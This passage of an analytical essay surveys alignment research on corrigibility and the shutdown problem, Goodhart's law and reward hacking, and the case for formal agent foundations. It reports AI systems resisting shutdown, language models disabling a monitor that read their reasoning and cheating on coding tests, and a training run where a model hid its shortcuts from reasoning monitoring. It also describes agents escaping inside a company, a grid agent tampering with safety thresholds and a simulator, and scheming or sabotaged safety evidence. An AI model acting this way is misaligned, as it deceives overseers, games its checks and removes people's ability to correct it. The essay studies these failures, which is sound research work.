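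This proposal works well when resisting shutdown uses resources, but it has trouble with the earlier failures. If putting a shutdown function in its machines reduces output by 1 gram, the agent makes less diamond in both one-day and two-day histories, so it has no reason to include one. The coin problem can also return. Suppose the coin's reward comes on the second day and there is already some chance of shutdown after the first. With the arm in place, the agent runs for both days only if the coin lands heads. This raises the average for two-day histories from 5 to 10, while one-day histories yield nothing with or without the arm. An agent that compares averages within each length would therefore build the arm.

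In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) objects instead that the agent treats even a very small chance of continuing after a shutdown command as guaranteed. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that people should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting that loss.

### Ranked objectives

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the case for combining incomplete preferences with absolute priorities. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds a whole design around priorities. Nayebi first argues that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where the agent can switch itself off, rewire its reward, or cause a catastrophe that its reward function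 wrongly scores as good. The proposed agent has five separate objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds up its scores on all five objectives, using weights large enough that doing the task better can never justify failing a safety objective. For tasks worth between −10 and 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough in the most favourable case. In the earlier off-switch example with a human who is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1 for the task and acting is worth 2. Waiting also earns 43 for deference, while acting loses 43, so waiting totals 44 and acting totals −41, leaving aside the other objectives. With these weights, the agent would wait even if the human were always wrong.

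This removes the dependence on the robot's prior that Carey and Neth criticised. But the agent now asks for approval before every action, so the self-driving car would wait for the toddler's permission each time. The model also includes no downside to asking.

Nayebi extends the result to tasks with many steps and to objectives learned imperfectly from data, and bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. However, the theorem's conditions can all hold only if the discount factor γ is below 0.1, which means the agent values a reward at the next step at less than a tenth of the same reward now. This limit follows because one of the safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of all the weights. That margin is always smaller than α, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while the other conditions make the sum larger than 4.5α.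 Over ten steps, the bound also multiplies the learning error by more than a billion. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about agents that plan ahead.

Nayebi's agent has little reason to build the arm that presses its button, because switching itself off scores as badly as acting without approval. The agent's measure of whether the off switch still works would have to detect less direct methods. Nayebi requires new agents to inherit the same five objectives, but this prevents the machinery problem only if the designers can recognise everything that counts as a new agent.

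### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson first lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without any loss, so it has no reason to accept a loss to prevent one in another way. Hudson then rewards the agent for accepting the shutdown or change.

For each action, Hudson calculates *Q*, the total reward that an agent with the original goal would expect if it took the action and refused any update. The new agent receives this amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

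$$R_C=Q(\text{action, refusing updates})+\delta\times[\text{accepts updates}]$$

The new agent's discount factor is 0, so it cares only about this immediate payment and gains nothing by surviving to collect more.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, the chance of a request is one half, and δ is 0.1:

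| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Block requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if someone requests it. Hudson proves that this method works for any goal that doesn't directly value the agent's own goals, and that the agent loses no performance before someone requests an update.

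The method also solves the coin problem. Because *Q* assumes that the agent refuses to shut down, having an arm press the button after tails would change nothing. Both options are worth 5, and any value lost in building the arm makes that option worse. Soares and colleagues had suggested looking for a calculation of this kind.

Handling the machinery problem requires an extension that lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates and penalises it for creating incorrigible ones. Hudson assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents and leaves a general definition to others. Nayebi's proposal has much the same gap.

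Carey's example of reusing the button's parts is still a problem. If dismantling the button brings a small benefit, *Q* includes that benefit, and the new agent dismantles the button. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and that designers must ensure the agent loses at least a little by interfering with the update system.

In a simple grid world, agents that Hudson trained with this method usually accepted legitimate shutdown requests instead of using the button that blocked them. Agents trained with standard methods almost never behaved as intended. Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models' goal was to pass the tests and they knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When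 Hudson's prompt described the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, as the original goal encouraged them to. Because Hudson changed only the prompt, the language-model test shows that these models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but not that training would give them one.

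## What happens when the specified goal is slightly wrong

If an agent accepts correction, its designers may be able to repair a faulty goal, but only if they notice the fault in time. How much time they have depends on how quickly results get worse when an agent works hard toward a goal that is almost right. Theorists have proved that the damage can be unlimited under some conditions, but it is much less clear how often those conditions hold.

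### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable goal used in place of the intended one. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The idea comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on British monetary policy.

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. Suppose a company wants presses that make a lot of diamond. If it tests a thousand presses once each and buys the one with the best result, it will probably get one that did unusually well by chance. A measure can also track the goal over the usual range but fail at the extremes, as when running a press faster makes more diamond until the press breaks. Or a measure can correlate with the goal without causing it. Busy presses are warm, for example, but heating an idle press makes no diamond.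 Finally, people can game a measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look selective and improve their ratings.

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy reward leads to poor results on the true reward, which captures what the designers intended. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

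### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal, the proxy, includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot gradually increases the value of the proxy until it is as high as the constraints allow.

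In a simple case, two goods share a budget of 10, so *x* + *y* = 10. The true value is ln *x* + ln *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone.

| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Up to *x* = 5, the proxy and the true value rise together, so the proxy would look excellent in early tests. Beyond that point, increasing *x* lowers the true value, because the loss from reducing *y* is greater than the gain from raising *x*. As *y* approaches zero, the true value falls without limit.

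Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further to raise one that the proxy counts. Their main theorem identifies when this is disastrous. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually drive the person's utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

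They prove that this holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns guarantee this, given two technical conditions. The example qualifies if we measure each good by its logarithm, which has no lower limit.

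The collapse in the example happens because the goods share one budget and the robot increases its proxy as far as it can. It also depends on the logarithm, since no amount of *x* can make up for losing all of *y*. If the true value were √*x* + √*y*, it would fall only from 4.47 at *x* = 5 to 3.16 at *x* = 10.

A floor under *y* has a similar effect. If the robot can't take *y* below 1, it stops at a true value of 2.20, which is disappointing but not catastrophic. Many things people care about probably have such a floor, but this helps little if the floor is human extinction.

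Getting the weights wrong can be much less harmful than leaving something out. With the proxy 0.9 ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y*, which gives *x* nine times the weight of *y*, the robot chooses *x* = 9 and again stops at 2.20. But including everything in the proxy isn't always enough. With the proxy *x* + 0.9*y*, a unit of *x* is always worth more than a unit of *y*, so the robot gives up all of *y*, even though the weights look nearly right.

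### Leaving things alone, or revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider one remedy in which the robot keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its present level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in the person's utility. Suppose the robot starts with *x* = 3, *y* = 5 and 2 units of the budget unspent. It would raise *x* to 5 and stop, increasing the person's utility from 2.71 to 3.22. But the robot needs information about which attributes to hold fixed, and the designers used an incomplete proxy because they couldn't list everything that mattered.

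The person could instead revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its proxy. Against such a robot, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in its proxy.

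With that assumption, the person can give the robot a proxy made up of the attributes where extra resources currently add the most utility, and update it as priorities shift. Utility then rises as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot can also hold unmentioned attributes fixed, repeatedly moving resources from their least valuable use to their most valuable one leads to the best possible state. These results also assume that utility and the constraint have well-behaved shapes. In practice, the hard part would be noticing which omitted attribute had become scarce. The robot would also have to let people change its goal.

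### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues look for proxies so good that improving them can never make the true result worse. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

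Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen.

Rough values can also be good enough. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each never reverses the order of two cleaning plans. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

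These safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose each room is worth 1 and the robot is given the proxy that ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the whole house with probability 0.4, and otherwise doing nothing, scores 0.8 on the proxy but 1.2 on the true reward. The random policy is therefore worse than cleaning the attic according to the proxy, but better according to the true reward.

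The same method finds a disagreement for almost any proxy. Suppose both functions rate one policy best and another worst. By choosing between these two at random, with the right probability, the robot can match the value of any other policy. Cleaning the attic is as good as a one-half chance of cleaning the whole house according to the proxy, but only as good as a one-third chance according to the true reward. Any probability between one third and one half therefore produces a disagreement. The two functions avoid all such disagreements only if they give the same probability for every policy, which means that they rank all policies identically.

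Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. The result also holds for the sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies, because those sets still contain continuous ranges of policies.

A finite list of policies helps because it can leave out the mixtures that cause the problem. As long as the list contains at least two policies that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that distinguishes some policies but doesn't match the true reward's ranking. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward toward a function that would reverse one of its preferences. Before any preference reverses, two policies must tie. A proxy taken from that point loses a distinction but reverses no preferences.

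This very strict standard counts a proxy as hackable even if it differs from the true reward only over something an agent would never discover, such as a way to solve climate change when the agent is learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect proxies, and optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the standard clearly too restrictive and argue that a useful definition should specify how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking.

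Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. They still recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking that policy before deploying it.

### How much information a safe goal needs

A proxy can rank some policies wrongly without causing a disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to give an extremely capable agent to avoid a disaster. They study "consequentialist" objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The designer chooses the proxy in advance, and the agent maximises it with perfect knowledge of the environment.

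Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two reference points. The first is the best expected result of a policy chosen in complete ignorance, like that of a robot with an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and lie there. The second is the result when an extremely capable agent maximises a reward function chosen in ignorance, perhaps by rearranging the world into something useless to people. They have in mind settings where the second result is much worse than the first.

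In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability *p* and attainable with probability *q*, independently of all the others. For the agent to reach a safe outcome at least a fraction *v* of the time, where *v* is greater than *p*, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{q}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{p}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right]$$

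The bracket is small when safe outcomes are common and grows as they become rarer. The factor 1/*q* appears because the agent probably can't attain the proxy's top-ranked outcome and has to move down the ranking, so the designer must get roughly the top 1/*q* outcomes mostly right.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The bracket is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Nobody could write that by hand, but it is small compared with the training data for large AI models.

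Marklund and colleagues give much larger numbers. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a full description of one. If half of all outcomes were safe, one bit would be enough to identify a safe one. Their conclusion therefore requires safe outcomes to be extraordinarily rare as well as individually hard to attain.

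The general theorem also assumes that what is attainable gives no information about the true reward, and that the reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for any other. The second assumption rules out ordinary generalisation, so telling the agent that one blackout is bad would teach it nothing about whether the next one is bad.

Another theorem covers the case where outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The bound then depends on how often the agent can attain at least one outcome in a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this might not make the designer's task any easier, but their argument assumes that an agent can attain either every outcome in a group or none of them. That seems unlikely for a group as broad as "the lights stay on".

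Marklund and colleagues give a plausible account of how things could go wrong, even if the numbers are uncertain. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and gets rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

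They also prove that a less powerful optimiser can do better with a poor proxy. This optimiser is penalised for departing from a set of default policies, which are the best available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. If some of the defaults are sometimes better than others, then for any positive amount of information there is a proxy and a strength of optimisation that beat the defaults on average. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof shows that a good setting exists, but a designer would still have to find it.

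All these results concern a goal that the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent could do better by continuing to learn what people want, but they leave the conditions for that to future work.

### Measuring a catastrophe

One weakness of this approach is that it judges disasters by what a very capable agent would do with an arbitrary goal, which is hard to know. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same researchers, criticizes a similar definition in an early version of their other paper for this reason and proposes a replacement.

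The baseline value, *V*₀, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, *V*⊥, is the expected value of a history that has no connection with what people want. To make this precise, they generate the history from the probability distribution with the shortest description. For any η between 0 and 1, they call performance *V* η-catastrophic if

$$V\le \eta V_{\perp}+(1-\eta)V_0.$$

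A robot that knocks over a vase brings performance only slightly below the baseline, so η is close to 0. At η = 1, the agent has in effect undone the benefits of everything people have built. In a grid world where people have already moved close to a good location, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A result of 3.9 is about halfway between them, so it is 0.5-catastrophic.

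They also discuss a Minecraft world in which someone has spent a long time building a city. A very short program can fill every position with a random block, and the result would almost certainly contain no decent buildings. It would also be very unlikely to contain something the person hates, such as a city of giant spiders, so the orthogonal value is far better than the worst possible outcome. This argument is informal, and a contrived programming language could reverse its conclusion, much as such a language could ruin AIXI's prior.

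Unlike a measure of the shortfall from optimal performance, the definition distinguishes broken vases from ruined cities. It doesn't show that any misaligned agent would come close to the orthogonal value. The proofs cover the grid world and some general limits on how much probability a simple distribution can assign to rare things.

### The case for limiting optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers need a "principled limit" on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. It argues that an objective never captures everything its developers want, and that training never satisfies the objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite, and training stops before reaching the optimum. The important question is how these errors behave under strong optimisation.

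When a score is slightly wrong, selecting more strictly can make the result worse. Suppose a company scores 10,000 designs accurately, except that a bug gives enormous scores to ten designs regardless of quality. Nearly all of the top 1,000 designs will be good, but the top ten will all be there because of the bug and will be no better on average than designs chosen at random.

In this example, the result doesn't fall below average, because the errors are unrelated to quality. Stronger selection can push the result below average only when large errors coincide with damage to the true goal, as they do when a robot increases *x* by using up *y*.

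Maier and colleagues rely on recent results by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and others about the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. If extremely good true results are more common than extreme errors, optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure these tails or locate the breaking point in advance. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and suggest stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity.

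This is a reasonable argument for caution, but developers can't use it to decide where to set the limit. They can't tell whether a proposed limit is safely below the breaking point if nobody can locate that point. Even without a formula for the true goal, developers could stop when results on independent checks start to get worse. That won't always work. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, and some harms may not show up in the checks.

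Imperfect training may also make a system safer by preventing it from maximising a bad proxy. This is the idea behind Goldilocks' law.

### A penalty on the model's reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The developers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the model could also avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcuts it took.

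Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that terms related to reward hacking became 61% less common during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the model's language would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. The drop in hacking-related terms was therefore a poor measure even of how many shortcuts the model disclosed.

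The penalty and the developers' intention fit the definition of a hackable pair, because a model that hides ten shortcuts can get a smaller penalty than one that takes a single shortcut and admits it. But the run doesn't resemble the unlimited collapse in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less open about its shortcuts, but doesn't show whether it also made shortcuts more common. The affected run was small and not part of any production model. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

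## The case for formal understanding before engineering

Google's misdirected penalty affected no product, but researchers who want theory to come before engineering worry about the same kind of mistake in a system that people can no longer correct. Soares and Fallenstein made most of their case in 2014. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Once a system is capable enough, people may be unable to correct a mistake in it.
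2. Tests can't cover situations that nobody foresaw.
3. A small error in such a system's goal can be catastrophic.
4. Designers can't have justified confidence in the system unless they know exactly what problem it is meant to solve.
5. Ordinary AI research won't supply that knowledge in time.
6. People can't safely leave the work to AI systems.

If all six hold, people should develop the theory before anyone builds such a system.

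### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Engineers usually improve a design by watching it fail and fixing it. The case for formal understanding before engineering assumes that this stops working once a system can resist the repair. Yudkowsky and Soares defended that assumption in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commenter on the post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raised a good objection, which accepts that a setting where mistakes kill you differs from one where they don't, but says the two may still be alike in the ways that matter. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, and lessons from weak systems might carry over to strong ones in the same way.

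However, a system that can take control has an option that its weaker predecessors never had, so their good behavior doesn't show what it will do with that option. The objection shows that experience with weaker systems is useful, but not that it is sufficient.

Another reply is that the physical world would slow a hostile system down. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that hauling material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack unnoticed. This is a reasonable argument against extinction within a few years, the claim Kaveh disputes. It is a weaker argument against the premise, because people could lose the ability to correct a system long before anyone dies, for instance if they couldn't find all its copies.

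The events of 2026 offer evidence both for and against this argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, but that OpenAI gave no public account until the end of July. People recovered from this, so an escape isn't necessarily final. But outsiders heard about it about two months late, and these agents were presumably much less capable than the ones the argument is about.

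### Tests and small errors

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of its designs used none of the capacitors human designers rely on. Instead, it used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. *MIRI's Approach* points out that if the goal had been a circuit that works anywhere, tests on a simulated board could have missed the problem, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception.

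A proof could have missed it too, because a theorem about the simulated board covers only what the simulation includes. Formal methods can therefore also fail in unforeseen situations. Soares argues that designers need to understand the search process as well as test its results. Someone who knows that a search will exploit anything available to it has a reason to check what is available. This knowledge helps but is far from a guarantee, and in this case people gained it from an experiment.

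Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that small errors *can* be catastrophic, at least in a model, but not that they usually are. Anyone who relies on this premise needs further reason to think that the errors designers actually make will be catastrophic.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the premise. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) summarises his view as two arguments, that people competent enough to build advanced AI would also be competent enough to test it, and that any AI clever enough to cause a catastrophe would be clever enough to understand the nuances of its instructions. The second argument confuses understanding a goal with having it. The rock-gathering agent could know that its user wanted diamonds and still gather rocks. Pinker's point is stronger for a system whose goal is to do what its instructions mean,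 but someone would still have to give it that goal.

### What the historical cases support

Soares and Fallenstein say that a formal understanding covers both what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should be expected to solve it. People can work on the first before there is a system to examine, but the second has to wait. In their chess example, Shannon's tree of moves defines what a practical program is approximating. Without it, they argue, it would be quite hard to justify confidence in any rule of thumb for choosing moves.

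Chess is good evidence that engineers can learn what to build from a theory, which Poe lacked. It is weaker evidence that a theory can give them reason to trust the result. Nobody proved that Deep Blue's rules of thumb were sound. People trusted the program because it won games, and testing it that way was safe because a lost game does no damage.

Probability theory is a better analogy. For centuries, people who tried to formalise uncertainty ran into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject firm foundations. Soares thinks neural network researchers could have got quite far without those foundations by inventing half-formed substitutes. But they would have lacked the idea of a prior, so they couldn't have checked for possibilities to which a system assigns zero probability and so can never learn about. The agent whose possible worlds contained no diamond seam had this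 fault. Hardly anyone tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but the theory helps with almost any design that has to handle uncertainty.

Even here, though, practical use came before the formal theory. In 1693, Edmond Halley calculated annuity prices from a table of deaths, 240 years before Kolmogorov published his axioms of probability.

Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" argues, in Rice and Manheim's summary, that trying to align an advanced AI while confused about minds and agency would be like trying to reach the Moon without calculus, let alone Newtonian physics. The Moon moves at about 1 kilometre per second, so it travels about 260,000 kilometres during a three-day flight. A crew that pointed its rocket at the Moon and held that course would miss by a distance comparable to the whole journey. Better engines wouldn't help much, and the crew couldn't work out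 the law of gravity from a few near misses.

But people had built rockets for centuries before Newton and used them in battles where rough aim was enough. So the analogy works only if alignment is more like hitting the Moon than hitting an army, which the dialogue can illustrate but not establish.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has come before theory in many cases. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Deep learning is harder to reconcile with their argument. In 2015 Soares described researchers developing neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well, and the same approach has since produced today's most capable AI systems.

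They reply that some theory must come first in safety-critical applications, where mistakes can cost lives. That broad claim doesn't fit the steam engine, since boiler explosions killed thousands of people while engineers learned to build safer boilers. Engineers could learn from each explosion because plenty of them were still alive to study the wreckage. The historical case for theory first therefore depends heavily on the premise that a mistake may be impossible to correct. Without that premise, the record mostly suggests that theory makes engineering better and less deadly, which is a good reason to fund theory but not to delay engineering until the theory is ready.

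### Who will do the work, and when

The 2014 agenda deliberately focused on problems that ordinary research seemed likely to neglect. It described program verification as crucial for reliable software but left it out because an active community was already studying it. Far more people work on AI safety now than in 2014, and Rice and Manheim report the objection that research on machine learning systems can also clear up confusion about minds and agency. MIRI replies that most of the field works on topics that miss the central difficulties. This reply depends on MIRI's judgment of what those difficulties are, so it won't persuade people who disagree with that judgment.

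The words "in time" raise a more serious problem. Soares and Fallenstein wrote for readers who thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 without a slowdown. If that is roughly right, ordinary research and agent foundations may both fail to produce the theory in time. Jurkovic advises most people in AI safety to spend the next 6 to 12 months seeking a pause or a much slower pace, while some continue to work on alignment in case neither happens.

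In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, one reader argued, more hopefully, that conceptual progress can be sudden. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to absolute rest, and then Einstein published special relativity. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions, so their failure is weak evidence about what is possible. The point is fair, but the reader's examples (Einstein, Newton and Darwin) are all famous successes, and probability theory took centuries to develop.

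Soares and Fallenstein give two reasons not to simply leave this work to AI systems. First, if a system has an incentive to deceive its programmers, they can't trust it to design agents that lack that incentive, whereas a system with a poor visual sense could still make honest contributions to computer vision. Second, people need to understand a task before they can delegate it. Someone who knows the theory of ideal Bayesian inference can ask a machine for faster approximations to it, but without the theory they could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and couldn't tell whether the answer was any good.

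This premise has weakened, since AI systems now prove difficult theorems and a computer can check every step, even if people don't trust the system that wrote the proof. The check confirms that the proof establishes the stated theorem, but people must still decide whether that theorem is the one they need. The premise therefore still holds mainly in its claim about knowing what problem to solve. Soares and Fallenstein also never wanted people to do all the research themselves. They expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later research if people could trust it enough, and wanted to find the minimum that people had to understand first.

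AI labour is especially hard to trust when the work is the evidence of safety. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* describes a hypothetical case in which favourable evidence has reduced the probability of scheming, where an AI only pretends to share its developers' aims, to 3%, or odds of about 32 to 1 against. To reduce the risk to about 0.25%, or 400 to 1 against, developers would need further evidence that is 13 times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. Huge amounts of work by earlier AI systems might produce that evidence, but developers would have to know that those systems hadn't sabotaged it.

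### The argument from unknown mistakes

Daniel Dewey, who proposed agents that learn their utility function in 2011, later led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Dewey tried to reconstruct why MIRI thought its mathematics was so important. Dewey and colleagues spent more than 100 hours on detailed versions that linked particular problems to particular disasters, but felt that these didn't capture MIRI's view. The version that Dewey found most compelling mentions no specific failure:

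- Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and past some point people may be unable to intervene.
- Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
- Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
- So without such an account, a catastrophe is likely.

Some invented numbers show how the steps fit together. Suppose a design involves 200 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of an unnoticed mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is

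$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%.$$

If better understanding reduces the chance of a mistake in each decision to 0.1%, the chance of making at least one mistake falls to about 18%. No one needs to know in advance which mistakes the theory will prevent, just as nobody knew what Turing's work on computation would be good for. But if only one mistake in a hundred is catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe is only about 2%, even without better understanding. The case for alarm rests mostly on the claim that minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, which is the least supported part of the argument.

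Soares described MIRI's view similarly that year, saying that the research should help "in a gestalt way" with many known failures and perhaps with unknown ones. The case therefore survives the refutation of any one account of how AI could go wrong, but it is also hard to test. Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal agents are unsatisfying, but doubted that better ones would describe real systems, and gave the research only about a 10% chance of being very helpful.

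### Four claims that need different evidence

Rice and Manheim distinguish four claims that different defenders make in support of highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations that looks for a principled account of reasoning and decision-making.

| Claim | What the research would provide | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that makes AI safer | One design flaw that the theory exposed, with no larger boost to dangerous capabilities |
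| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, even without a finished theory | Engineers who avoid or fix failures because they have the concepts |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | One capable agent that people built this way and understand |
| Prediction | A theory that forecasts roughly what any agent will do | Correct forecasts for many kinds of agent, including ones nobody designed by hand |

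The easiest claim to defend is that formal research is incidentally useful. Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory, thinks such research helps people recognise failures that flawed decision procedures would cause. The machinery problem is arguably an example, since it exposed a fault in utility indifference before anyone built an indifferent agent. But incidental usefulness is not a reason to prefer this research to other safety work. Dai himself stopped working on decision theory, partly because he was concerned that it might speed up AI capabilities more than safety.

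Most MIRI researchers seem to have had deconfusion in mind. Demski has said that there may be no true theory of rationality to find, but that safety work seems fairly hopeless while people are so confused about agency. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that a clearer but imprecise theory can support conclusions about the things it directly describes, but errors build up when people use those conclusions to design something else. In economics, by contrast, a precise theory would let someone reason from individual preferences through markets to inflation and recessions without the reasoning becoming unreliable.

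Precise specification and prediction both need a theory of that quality. Shah doubts that MIRI's methods will produce one, and Christiano suspects that good reasoning is inherently messy. Prediction is the more demanding goal because it has to work for whatever somebody builds, while precise specification requires only one design that people understand. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who claimed that such general prediction would be possible, though some critics seem to have assumed that MIRI did. Wentworth does aim at prediction. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which adds no new laws to quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate directly from those laws.

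Neural network behavior that the theory didn't forecast is therefore evidence against using the theory for prediction, but not, at least in principle, against using it for precise specification. However, a design that people understand protects nobody if a less well understood system becomes powerful first. The case for precise specification thus depends on evidence about what developers will choose to build, which no theorem can supply.

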